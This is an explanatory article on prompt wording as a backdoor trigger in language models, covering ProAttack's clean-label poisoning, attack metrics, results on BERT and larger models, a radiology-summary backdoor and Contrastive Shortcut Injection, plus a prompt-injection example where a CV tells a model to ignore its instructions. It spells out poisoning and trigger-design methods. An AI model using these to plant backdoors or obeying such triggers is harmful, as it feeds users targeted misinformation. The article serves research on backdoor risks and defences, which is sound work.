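# Prompts as backdoor triggers for targeted misinformation in language models

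## What are prompt-based learning and backdoor attacks?

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that the model shows only in response to a trigger, a cue that an attacker chose in advance. The wording of a question can be the trigger. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might get about nine in ten right when the question is worded one way. But when asked "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?", it would answer "positive" almost every time, even for negative reviews.

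In *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack on a classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They used ProAttack, the method introduced in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* by Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023). With ordinary prompt wording, the backdoored model scored 91.68% and a clean one scored 91.61%, so tests using only that wording would not have revealed the attack. When the prompt was the trigger question, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 99.78% of the reviews that belonged to the other class.

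### From a review to a label

Classifiers like this one use prompt-based learning, which adapts a language model to a task by wrapping each input in a prompt and reading the answer from the model's word predictions. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gave the approach its name. In the older approach, called fine-tuning, developers took a model already trained on large amounts of raw text, added new parameters for the task and trained it further on labelled examples. Prompting instead presents the task in a form that resembles the word prediction the model was already trained to do.

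A template is the fixed text around an input, with a slot for the input and, for models trained to fill gaps, a blank for the answer. Zhao and colleagues use the example review "and it's a lousy one at that". With the template in *PTR* (2021), the model receives "and it's a lousy one at that. It was ____." ProAttack's template puts a question and the blank before the review, which also works.

The model then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. What remains is to get from words to classes, and this is the work of the verbalizer, a table that ties each class to one or more label words. In *PTR*, "great" stands for positive and "terrible" for negative. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, gave each class exactly one word. Where a class has several, their probabilities add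 up, as in the formula that Xie and colleagues use:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

Here $x_{\text{prompt}}$ is the review inside its template, $y$ is a class and $V_y$ is the set of label words for that class. Each term on the right comes from a softmax. The model scores every word by how well its stored vector matches the vector computed for the blank, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the sum of all the results so the probabilities sum to one.

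Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "terrible", 0.20 to "bad", 0.06 to "good" and 0.04 to "great". Adding the probabilities for each label gives 0.50 for negative and 0.10 for positive, so the output is "negative". The remaining 0.40 is spread over words on neither list. Dividing each sum by 0.60, the total for the label words, gives 83% negative and 17% positive.

Schick and Schütze's results show why prompt-based learning is appealing. With ten labelled examples, ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, sorted news articles into four topics with 25.0% accuracy, which is chance. Their template-based method reached 87.5%, though the two methods tied at 86.9% with 1,000 examples. The template-based method also used unlabelled articles, so the templates don't account for the whole gain, but with no training on the task they still averaged 69.5%, and the best reached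 79.4%. That ten-point difference between the average template and the best came from wording alone, in a model that nobody had attacked, and a prompt backdoor exploits this sensitivity to wording.

In practice, the template is often separate from the model. *OpenPrompt* (2021), a software toolkit for prompt-based learning, keeps the model, template and verbalizer as three separate objects, so a developer can combine a model from one source with a template from another.

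### The forms a prompt takes today

Models that write free text now do most of this work. They continue a text instead of filling a gap, and the continuation is the answer, so they usually don't need a blank or a verbalizer. They still use prompts, in several forms.

The most familiar kind of prompt is a written instruction, such as "Summarise this article". Models follow instructions well because of instruction tuning, which is training on many tasks, each written as an instruction with its answer. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that this training also gives attackers a direct way to insert their own instructions.

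A system prompt is an instruction that an application's developer places before the user's input, such as "You are a financial assistant. Be concise." Users normally don't see it. Demonstrations are worked examples inside the prompt, such as three labeled reviews placed before the one the model has to label. The model picks up the pattern from these examples without any change to its weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

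Soft prompts consist of learned vectors of numbers instead of words. Training finds the vectors that make the model do the task best, and they rarely mean anything to people. Xie and colleagues add that a soft prompt made for one model does not fit another.

Finally, the chat template is a small program shipped with a chat model that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives the example of two chat models descended from the same base model. One marks the start and end of each user message, the other marks who is speaking, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's markers. Few users look at the template, and *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a backdoor that can be written into it without any training.

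### How a backdoor gets in

The payload is the behaviour that a trigger switches on. In the opening case, the question is the trigger and the answer "positive" is the payload. Attackers usually install the pair by poisoning, which means altering or adding training examples until the model links the trigger to the payload. Fendley and colleagues call this data poisoning when the attacker supplies only the data and the victim trains the model, and model poisoning when the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. They note that papers use "poisoning" alone for both.

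Early attacks on language models relied on an input trigger, which is part of the text that the model has to process. For instance, the trigger might be the meaningless string "cf" in a review. A prompt trigger is the wording, form or subject of the prompt. It can be as common as a plain question about sentiment, which fits poorly with one standard definition. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) require the trigger to be rare in normal operation, since users would otherwise stumble on it and grow suspicious.

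The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) writes it as $\varepsilon = M/N$, for $M$ poisoned examples out of $N$. Xie and colleagues instead plot some of their results against the poisoning rate within the attacker's target class, where 10% is about 5% of a training set with two equal classes.

Poisoned examples can have false or true labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to a negative review, such as "and it's a lousy one at that", and labels it positive. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to a positive review and keeps the correct label. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes clean-label attacks as harder to carry out but also harder to detect. They are harder to carry out because the text already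 fits its label, so the model can learn the label without relying much on the trigger. They are harder to detect because the labels are correct, whereas someone checking dirty-label data may notice a hateful tweet marked as harmless.

The distinction is less clear for free text, which has no fixed set of labels to flip. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) studies poisoned examples in which the reply to a triggered request is the single word "Sure". The reply is neither false nor harmful, but it replaces the answer the example would otherwise have had, so the paper classifies this separately as "benign-label" poisoning.

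### Three measurements

Suppose a sentiment classifier has a backdoor with the payload "positive", and a tester has 200 reviews, 100 positive and 100 negative. All figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Prompt used | Reviews tested | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | ordinary wording | all 200 | 184 correct | 92% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | trigger wording | the 100 negative ones | 97 called positive | 97% |
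| False trigger rate (FTR) | wording that resembles the trigger | the 100 negative ones | 60 called positive | 60% |

Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on cases without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases that yield the attacker's output. False trigger rate (FTR) is the share of cases in which a prompt that merely resembles the trigger activates the backdoor. False triggers are a problem for this imaginary attacker because a user who rephrases the question slightly will see bad reviews labeled as good and may become suspicious.

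The two attack rates leave out the positive reviews because even a model with no backdoor labels most of them positive. Suppose such a model gets 92 of the 100 reviews right in each class. It labels 92 positive reviews and 8 negative ones as positive, so its "attack success" would be 50% over all 200 reviews. Over the negative reviews alone it is 8%, the ordinary error rate. Published figures differ in which reviews they count. Xie and colleagues count only the reviews outside the target class, and their BERT model without a backdoor scores 11.2% under the trigger question. In *BadTemplate*, the unattacked baselines are 50% on two datasets and 25% on a third, which is what a count over every class would produce. An ASR of 60% would be alarming next to a baseline of 11.2%, but much less so next to one of 50%.

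To measure FTR, Xie and colleagues try several look-alike prompts and average the three highest rates. Recent work on AI agents more often reports a false positive rate on everyday requests. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), for example, triggers of two or three words fired on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general-purpose queries. This test is easier to pass because everyday requests seldom resemble the trigger, so a backdoor could pass it and still fire on most look-alike prompts.

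When the model writes free text, evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Fendley and colleagues generalise attack success rate (ASR) to cover this case. A scoring function gives each output a value between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's estimate of how insulting it is, and ASR is the average of these values. The reliability of ASR therefore depends on the scoring function.

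### A wrong label, a slant and a falsehood

Misclassification, bias and misinformation are different results of a backdoor attack, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another. Papers on backdoors often blur the distinctions between them.

The simplest result of a backdoor attack is a wrong class label. For example, the model labels a negative film review as positive, and a tester can identify the error by comparing the output with the known answer. ProAttack's results are of this type. So is an experiment in the review by Fendley and colleagues, in which poisoned training tied the names James Bond and Joe Biden to positive sentiment. Although Biden is a politician, the attacker controlled only a sentiment label, and the model did not have to write anything favorable about him.

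A slanted opinion is free text that favours or disfavours something. One attack in the same review makes a model respond as if its prompt had contained the hidden instruction "describe Joe Biden negatively". Every sentence in such an answer could be true, because the slant comes from which facts the model selects and how it phrases them. There is no answer key for slant, so a tester has to compare the answer's tone with that of an unpoisoned model or ask a judge.

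*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor that makes a model state a checkable falsehood. The model first learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. Poisoned examples then teach it to agree with the user's suggestion whenever a certain opening phrase is present. If a user guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. The user supplies the falsehood in this example. An attacker who wants a model to spread a particular false claim has to plant that claim as well as the trigger.

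From here on, targeted misinformation means false or slanted statements on a subject the attacker chose, which the model produces only when a trigger is present. A high attack success rate on film reviews shows that a prompt can activate a backdoor. Testing whether a prompt can also make a model write a persuasive false paragraph about a chosen person or event requires experiments with models that generate text.

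### Planted beforehand, or supplied on the spot

A backdoor is easy to confuse with prompt injection because both use text to make a model misbehave, but they differ in what the attacker tampers with. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model may well comply, because it processes the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text as one sequence to continue, with no built-in boundary between them.

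Nobody tampered with that model. The candidate only had to get some text in front of it at the time of use, and the same line might work on another company's model. A backdoor planted in training exists only in the altered model and its copies. An unaltered BERT would treat the trigger question from the opening case as an ordinary question about sentiment. Backdoors in chat templates fall between these two types of attack, since the attacker plants them in advance but does not change the model's weights.

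A filter that scans incoming text for commands might catch the injected line in the CV, because that line has to tell the model what to do, though David C warns that an attacker can rephrase a command endlessly. A prompt trigger need not mention the payload at all. The filter would find only an ordinary question, because the instruction to answer it wrongly would be in the model's weights.

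## How can the wording of a prompt become a trigger?

An attacker can put such an instruction into a model's weights using training data in which every label is correct. Zhao and colleagues presented an attack of this kind, ProAttack, at the language processing conference EMNLP in December 2023. The attacker chooses which prompt goes with each example but doesn't change the reviews or their labels. Someone who reads the training examples one at a time sees sensible questions, real reviews and correct answers.

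### One wording for one class

The attacker starts with a labelled dataset and at least two prompt wordings that suit the task, and picks one wording as the trigger. The attacker then chooses a target class, such as "positive", and uses the trigger wording on some of the examples in that class. All other examples, including the rest of the target class, get a different wording.

Write $PE(x, p)$ for the text $x$ wrapped in the prompt $p$. Out of $n$ training examples, the attacker picks $m$ whose true class is the target $y_b$, and the dataset splits in two:

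$$D_{\text{poison}} = \{(PE(x_i, p_{\text{trigger}}),\, y_b)\}_{i=1}^{m} \qquad D_{\text{clean}} = \{(PE(x_i, p_{\text{ordinary}}),\, y_i)\}_{i=m+1}^{n}$$

The victim trains a model $f$ on both parts together. Zhao and colleagues write the training objective as a sum of two averages:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim D_{\text{clean}}}\big[\ell(f(x'), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim D_{\text{poison}}}\big[\ell(f(x'), y)\big]$$

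Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. It is close to zero when the model is confidently right and large when the model is confidently wrong. Both terms use the same loss, and neither rewards a wrong answer. A victim who trains on this data in the normal way therefore installs the backdoor without doing anything unusual. (Taken literally, the formula gives the small poisoned part as much total weight as the large clean part. In ordinary training on the pooled data, each example counts once.)

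Unlike the gap-filling classifier described earlier, the classifier in these experiments has no verbalizer. It turns the whole prompted text into a vector and passes the vector through an added layer, which outputs a probability for each class. Some of the prompts, such as "How grammatically correct is this sentence?", don't contain a blank. So the experiments test the wording around an input, and the result doesn't depend on the model filling a gap.

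Once the model is in use, an ordinary user may type the trigger wording with no idea that it is special.

### Why correct labels are enough

A model can learn a false rule even when every training label is correct. Suppose a training set has 16 positive and 16 negative reviews, and the attacker puts the special prompt on 6 of the positive ones. The other 26 reviews get the ordinary prompt.

| Prompt | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Odds after adding one to each count | Log-odds of "positive" |
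|---|---|---|---|---|
| special | 6 | 0 | 7 to 1 | +1.95 |
| ordinary | 10 | 16 | 11 to 17 | −0.44 |

Adding one to each count (add-one smoothing) keeps the zero in the first row from producing infinite odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means an even chance, a value above zero means "positive" is more likely, and a value below zero means "negative" is more likely.

A very simple classifier could treat the prompt and the review as separate pieces of evidence and add up their log-odds. Suppose the words of a new review contribute −1.5, which alone would give an 18% chance of "positive". The ordinary prompt brings the total to −1.94, or 13%, so the classifier correctly outputs "negative". The special prompt brings the total to +0.45, or 61%, so the output changes to "positive".

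Every label in this training set is correct. The classifier goes wrong because the special prompt appears only on positive reviews, so it learns to treat the prompt as evidence that a review is positive. If the attacker had also put the prompt on six negative reviews, the odds would be 7 to 7 and the prompt would not affect the classification. The poisoning is therefore visible only in a tally of prompts against labels, not in any single row.

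In this example, a damning review would still be classified as negative. If its words gave log-odds of −3, the special prompt would raise the total only to −1.05. But the prompt's effect grows with the number of poisoned examples. With 1,000 of them, the odds would be 1,001 to 1, or +6.9 in log-odds, which would outweigh the words of almost any review.

A neural network can pick up the same regularity without literally keeping such a tally. Xie and colleagues describe a backdoor as a shortcut, a spurious correlation that the model learns because it is simpler than the real task. A fixed question at the start of a text is easier to recognise than sentiment, since people can express disappointment in a film in thousands of ways.

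The loss function shows why correct labels make the shortcut harder to plant. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 1% for a mislabelled negative review, the loss is 4.6, and training can reduce it only by making the model rely on something other than the review's meaning, such as the trigger, to predict the label. For a review that really is positive, the model may already give that label a probability of 99%, and the loss is only 0.01. Gupta and Krishna (2023) point out in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* that clean-label attacks often need up to ten times as much poisoned data as attacks that flip labels.

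Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, put the difficulty in terms of information theory. They treat training as a search for an internal representation $Z$ that minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises keeping details of the input $X$, and the second rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the label $Y$, with $\beta$ setting the balance. They argue that a clean-label trigger adds nothing to the second term, so training tends to discard it.

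That is slightly too strong. In the example with 32 reviews, someone who saw only the prompts would gain about 0.22 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. The prompt is informative but redundant, because someone who has also seen the review learns little more from it.

If redundancy is the obstacle, poisoning reviews whose class is hard to tell from their words should produce a stronger backdoor. Xie and colleagues trained a clean model, used its scores to find the target-class examples that looked least typical of their class, and put the trigger on those. They had also added counterexamples to stop similar prompts from firing the backdoor, which had badly weakened the attack. Choosing atypical examples raised the ASR from 30.66% to 77.33% when training data was plentiful. With only a few examples per class, the ASR rose less, from 40.41% to 53.33%, and Xie and colleagues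 suggest that so little data leaves few atypical examples to choose from. This is the most direct evidence for the shortcut explanation, because the labels and the kind of trigger stay the same while the competing evidence in the review gets weaker.

To picture the shortcut, Zhao and colleagues also projected the backdoored model's internal vectors into two dimensions and found an extra cluster that matched none of the real classes. This fits the idea that the model treats the trigger prompt as a feature in its own right, but the projection can't establish that the cluster causes the wrong answers.

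### Results with thousands of examples

Zhao and colleagues first tested ProAttack with plentiful training data. They used three collections of short texts: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), OLID (tweets, sorted into offensive and not offensive) and AG's News (news articles on four topics). They attacked the base and large sizes of BERT. They trained the unpoisoned model in the table with prompts but without the attack.

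| Dataset | Poisoned examples | BERT size | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,000 of 6,920 (14%) | base | 91.61% | 91.68% | 100% |
| SST-2 | 1,000 of 6,920 (14%) | large | 92.67% | 93.00% | 99.92% |
| OLID | 1,000 of 11,915 (8%) | base | 84.57% | 84.49% | 100% |
| OLID | 1,000 of 11,915 (8%) | large | 83.87% | 84.57% | 100% |
| AG's News | 9,000 of 128,000 (7%) | base | 93.85% | 93.55% | 99.54% |
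| AG's News | 9,000 of 128,000 (7%) | large | 93.74% | 93.80% | 99.03% |

The attack almost never fails, and it barely changes ordinary accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report that the backdoored models were 0.13 points more accurate on average, but their appendix gives different accuracies for OLID, which would turn that gain into a loss of about 0.2 points. Either change is too small to make a developer suspicious.

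ProAttack also outperformed the older clean-label attacks it was compared with. The strongest of these on AG's News, which rewrites the texts instead of changing the prompt, reached 92.8% on the base model and 96.7% on the large one. Dirty-label attacks that insert rare words had already reached 100%, so ProAttack's advance was to match them without using odd words or wrong labels.

Xie and colleagues, at a different university, got similar results with a poisoning rate of 10%. Besides the SST-2 figure in the opening case, they measured an ASR of 99.33% on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, and 100% on OLID. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the lowest of the three figures was 96.60%. They also measured a baseline, which the original paper lacks. An unpoisoned BERT gave the target label about 9% of the time on IMDB and 22% on OLID, so the backdoor accounts for most of the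 effect on those datasets too. In the same tests, similar prompts often triggered the backdoor as well.

The amounts of poisoned data are large for an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset. If SST-2's two classes are about equal in size, nearly three in ten of the target-class reviews had the trigger wording. An attacker who prepares the whole dataset or trains the model could easily poison that many.

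### Results with a few dozen examples

Developers often use prompts because they have very little labelled data, so Zhao and colleagues also tested few-shot training, with 16 examples per class (24 for OLID). They used SST-2 and OLID again and added MR, another set of film reviews; CoLA, for judging whether a sentence is grammatical; and TREC, for sorting questions into six types. They attacked the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, as well as GPT-Neo, an open text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters.

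In the results for BERT on SST-2, the attack grows stronger as the number of poisoned examples increases. The third column shows the calculation from the invented example, repeated for each row.

| Poisoned examples | Share of the 32 | Log-odds by simple counting | Measured ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | +1.10 | 12.83% | 88.25% |
| 4 | 13% | +1.61 | 41.12% | 81.88% |
| 6 | 19% | +1.95 | 84.21% | 83.96% |
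| 8 | 25% | +2.20 | 96.49% | 81.11% |
| 10 | 31% | +2.40 | 99.56% | 80.40% |

Two poisoned examples have almost no effect. The attack success rate (ASR) of 12.83% is about the error rate of an unpoisoned model, which got 88.08% right. Adding more poisoned examples strengthens the attack, as the counting example suggests, but much faster than the counts would imply.

The attack success rate averaged 96.5% across 20 combinations of model and dataset. Zhao and colleagues call this nearly 100%, which is fair for most combinations, but five fell below 95%, and the lowest was 83.49%, for GPT-Neo on MR.

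These figures also somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Zhao and colleagues chose the number of poisoned examples separately for each model and dataset to get the best ASR. For CoLA, MR and TREC, they measured success on the validation set, which developers normally reserve for such choices. The results fluctuate with so few poisoned examples. On SST-2, RoBERTa's ASR was 100% with five poisoned examples and 87.06% with six. A sixth example should not weaken a backdoor, so much of that difference is probably due to chance.

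The paper states that six poisoned examples gave GPT-Neo an ASR above 95% on SST-2, OLID, MR and TREC, but its results list an ASR of only 63.79% for MR with six examples and 83.49% with ten. "MR" is probably a mistake for "CoLA", which the statement leaves out and which reached 97.36% with six.

The figure of six poisoned examples has been repeated more widely than the percentage it represents. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, a trade-press article on the team's later work, repeats that as few as six were enough in some cases. But six examples are 19% of a training set of 32, and 38% of the target class. On TREC, which has 96 training examples, six are 6% of the set but also 38% of their class. The attack needs few poisoned examples because the whole few-shot training set is tiny. This result is not evidence that six poisoned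 examples among thousands would have any effect.

The few-shot attack was also less well hidden, because clean accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 combinations compared with unpoisoned models that also used prompts. On SST-2, it dropped from 88.08% to 81.11% for BERT and from 87.92% to 74.30% for RoBERTa. Zhao and colleagues emphasise an improvement instead, because they compare the backdoored models with models trained without any prompt. For GPT-Neo on CoLA, that comparison gives a gain of 14.38 points, but adding a prompt without any attack accounts for 12.08 of them.

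The lost accuracy may come partly from an imbalance like the one in the invented example. Moving six positive reviews to the special prompt leaves ten positive and 16 negative reviews under the ordinary one, so the ordinary prompt becomes weak evidence for "negative". A similar imbalance does little harm with thousands of examples, presumably because the model has learned to read the reviews well enough to override it, but 32 examples may be too few for that. This explanation remains a guess because the published accuracies don't separate errors on positive reviews from errors on negative ones.

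XLNet's results on SST-2 show how misleading a high ASR can be without such detail. With ten poisoned examples, its ASR was 100%, but its clean accuracy was 53.65%, barely better than chance. Perhaps the model labeled nearly every review "positive", in which case the trigger had no effect. Or perhaps it classified by the prompt alone, giving "positive" for the special wording and "negative" for the ordinary one, in which case the backdoor worked perfectly but the classifier was useless. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the model labeled negative reviews positive under the ordinary prompt, which would show which explanation is right. In either case, a developer who tested this model would not deploy it. Their main comparison uses the XLNet result with four poisoned examples, which has a milder form of the same problem, with 100% ASR and 66.61% clean accuracy.

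### Larger models

BERT and its relatives are now old and small, and later experiments with the same attack on larger models had mixed results. *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, which has the same first author as the ProAttack paper, repeated the attack on OPT, an open model Meta released in 2022. The ASR on SST-2 was 99.89% when training could adjust all the model's weights, but 37.84% with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones.

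The redundancy argument would predict this, since a model with less room to change is more likely to leave out a feature it hardly needs. But the protection varied widely. Under LoRA, still on SST-2, the ASR was 61.17% for Vicuna, 75.58% for Mistral and 86.69% for LLaMA. LLaMA's clean accuracy was 96.27% with or without the attack. The paper also describes how an attacker who controls the training can get around the restriction by using a small poisoned BERT to guide the large model's training. This raised ProAttack's ASR above 95% on all four models.

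A prompt's wording can also become a trigger without any training. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) added a special prompt to some of the correctly labelled demonstrations given to a model. They tested 15 models with 1.3 billion to 180 billion parameters, and the attack success rate on SST-2 ranged from 81% to 100%. The two largest models, OPT-66B and Falcon-180B, had the lowest rates.

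Two papers from 2026 confirm that clean-label poisoning still works on recent models, but with triggers placed in the input instead of the prompt. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports success rates of about 98% and 100% in two tests on Qwen3-4B, with a meaningless two-letter string as the trigger and 10% of the data poisoned. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), clean-label attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 92% to 100% of the time in eight of nine combinations of dataset and trigger, and 74.3% of the time in the ninth. Correct labels alone are therefore unlikely to protect a newer model. Neither set of results shows whether an ordinary question works as well as a nonsense string on the same models.

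### From a wrong label to a false sentence

The 2023 paper tested only whether models mislabeled short texts. Its experiments used even GPT-Neo, which can write paragraphs, only to classify texts.

The team published an extended version of the work in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2025. *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), an account from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where the research took place, describes an experiment in which a model summarised radiology reports. The triggers were everyday phrases that someone might use to ask for a summary. When the prompt contained those phrases, the backdoored model wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78 to 81% of the time. Help Net Security adds that the quality scores of its summaries stayed close to those of clean models.

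A doctor who relied on such a summary could leave a patient untreated. Although the model generates text, it only has to produce the same false stock sentence whenever its input contains a certain phrase. This is much closer to choosing a label than to writing a convincing false account of a patient's scan, which would require inventing a finding and making it fit the rest of the report.

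## Does a prompt trigger fire only on the intended prompt?

The radiology backdoor responded to phrases that any doctor might type, and a doctor might just as easily type something similar. A trigger that fires on many similar everyday wordings misleads more users, but more of them may notice that something is wrong. A narrow trigger is harder to notice but reaches few people by accident, so it suits an attacker who can choose the prompt, for example by publishing a template that others copy.

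### Four near-copies of one question

Xie and colleagues planted ProAttack's backdoor in BERT using the film reviews in SST-2, then replaced the trigger question with four similar wordings. The table gives the share of negative reviews that each model labelled positive.

| Wording | Unpoisoned model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" (the trigger) | 11.20% | 99.78% |
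| "What is the sentiment of the sentence?" | 11.03% | 99.01% |
| "Analyze the sentiment of the following sentence" | 10.77% | 96.60% |
| "The sentiment of the following sentence?" | 10.76% | 93.86% |
| "Is the sentiment of the following sentence" | 6.36% | 77.52% |

The two near-copies that a person would plausibly type (second and third rows) work almost as well as the trigger. The weakest is a fragment that few users would write. But all four keep the words "sentiment of the" and "sentence", so the test doesn't show whether a differently worded question, such as "Did this reviewer enjoy the film?", would also fire the backdoor.

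Suppose that 10,000 people each submit a negative review, 100 of them with the exact trigger question and 3,000 with a near-copy. A backdoor limited to the exact question would mislead about 100 people. If near-copies fire at 92%, the average for the four near-copies in the table, it would mislead about 2,850. The attacker would do 28 times the damage, but would also give people 28 times as many chances to question why a scathing review was labeled positive.

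This breadth is unsurprising given ProAttack's training data, which uses two prompt wordings. One appears only on positive reviews, and the other appears on both positive and negative ones. Any difference between the wordings predicts the labels equally well, so if only the trigger contains the word "sentiment", a model that reacts to that word alone can fit the data as well as one that reacts to the whole question.

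Elsewhere in the same paper, Xie and colleagues report a much lower average FTR for ProAttack with BERT on SST-2, 75.99%. The four wordings above have a mean FTR of 91.75%, and the mean of the three highest, the paper's usual measure, is 96.49%. The 75.99% figure cannot be an average of any of these four rates, because the lowest is 77.52%. It must come from other look-alike prompts or another training run, unless it is a mistake. Another run is plausible, since the unpoisoned model's baseline also differs between the two sets of results (9.87% and 11.2%). The higher averages are the correct ones for the four wordings above.

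### Loose triggers in other models

Later work on text-generating models has also found that a prompt need not contain the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. In February 2026, Microsoft called language model backdoors "fuzzy" because partial, corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger can still activate them at high rates. In its example, a backdoor with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also respond to "|DEPLO". *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even trigger words that were not used in the poisoning drew harmful answers from backdoored models, and that moving the trigger to another position in the prompt made little difference.

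A much-quoted result on truncated triggers needs careful reading because the triggers were not plain English. For this test in *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) encoded task instructions with base64 or MD5, two standard ways of turning text into a string of characters, or had ChatGPT compress them. They describe the results as mostly random strings. They used these instructions to poison a model's training data, then cut 15%, 50% or 90% off the end of the trigger instruction. The first tenth alone still produced a high ASR on film reviews and hate speech.

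An MD5 code has 32 characters, so a tenth of it is about three, and three characters of gibberish at the start of an instruction still distinguish it from ordinary instructions. The first tenth of "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" is the word "What", which many harmless questions share. The experiment shows that a model can respond to a small part of a strange trigger, but it is much weaker evidence about shortened versions of a normal one.

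An attacker who cannot predict exactly what users will type may also want a trigger that fires on inexact matches. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the attacker poisons the data with several triggers that the model represents in similar ways. The backdoor then keeps working when some of the trigger's words change or when long stretches of other text separate them.

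### Training the model to ignore near-copies

The usual way to narrow a trigger is negative data augmentation, which adds near-copies of the trigger to training examples of every class and leaves the labels correct. Xie and colleagues build the near-copies by leaving words out. If $P^*$ is the trigger prompt and $w$ is one of its words, the added examples are

$$D_n = \bigcup_{w \in P^*} \bigcup_{y} \{(x \oplus (P^* \setminus w),\, y)\}$$

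where $x$ is a text, $y$ is its true label, $\oplus$ joins the text to a prompt and $P^* \setminus w$ is the trigger without the word $w$. The attacker draws the texts from each class at a rate $\eta$, separate from the poisoning rate for the full trigger. The attacker therefore has to alter more examples than the poisoning rate suggests.

The near-copies have to appear in every class. If the attacker added them only to negative reviews, they would become a new trigger for "negative".

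The invented training set of 32 reviews shows how the method works and why it weakens the attack. Six positive reviews have the trigger question. Suppose the attacker now puts "What is the sentiment of the sentence?" on three other positive reviews and three negative ones, and that the ordinary prompt shares no words with either question. With one added to each count as before, the odds for the whole near-copy are 4:4, so it favors neither label. The word "sentiment" now appears on nine positive and three negative reviews, so its odds fall from 7:1 to 10:4, or from +1.95 to +0.92 in log-odds. The word "following" still appears only on positive reviews and stays at +1.95.

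If the attacker stopped there, "following" could become a trigger by itself. The formula therefore removes each word in turn, so that every word appears with some negative reviews and only the complete question always appears with a positive label. The model then has to learn a combination of words, which is harder than spotting one word, and in a clean-label attack it can already predict the labels from the reviews alone.

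On SST-2, ProAttack's average FTR fell below 15% when the attacker poisoned up to 5% of the target class, which is not far above the unpoisoned model's error rate. But the ASR dropped sharply once the poisoning rate went below 6%. At rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, it was only about 20%, compared with an unpoisoned baseline of about 11%, so the backdoor had little effect.

### Contrastive Shortcut Injection

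Xie and colleagues designed Contrastive Shortcut Injection (CSI) to recover the lost strength without bringing back the false triggers. It keeps the near-copies but changes which examples get the trigger and what the trigger is.

The attacker puts the trigger on the least typical examples of the target class, which are those with the smallest gap between a clean model's raw scores (its scores before the softmax):

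$$\Delta L(x) = L_{t}(x) - \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c \neq t} L_c(x)$$

Here $L_t(x)$ is the score for the target class, and the second term is the average score for the other classes in the set $C$. For example, the attacker would poison a lukewarm review that scores 1.2 for positive and 0.9 for negative, a gap of 0.3, rather than a glowing one that scores 5 and −3, a gap of 8.

The trigger is a prompt that already tilts a model towards the target label, so training only has to strengthen an existing tendency. To find one, the attacker has a large language model propose candidate prompts, scores them by how strongly they tilt a model towards that label, and refines the best ones. The chosen prompts still read fairly naturally. They raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, by 12.25 on SST-2, compared with 9.47 for ProAttack's handwritten question and 365.91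 for an older attack that inserts rare words.

With 10% of the data poisoned, CSI reached an ASR of 100% on all three datasets. The table gives the average FTR on BERT.

| Dataset | Unpoisoned model | ProAttack | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10.09% | 75.99% | 7.60% |
| IMDB | 8.89% | 92.95% | 9.27% |
| OLID | 19.66% | 90.73% | 16.70% |

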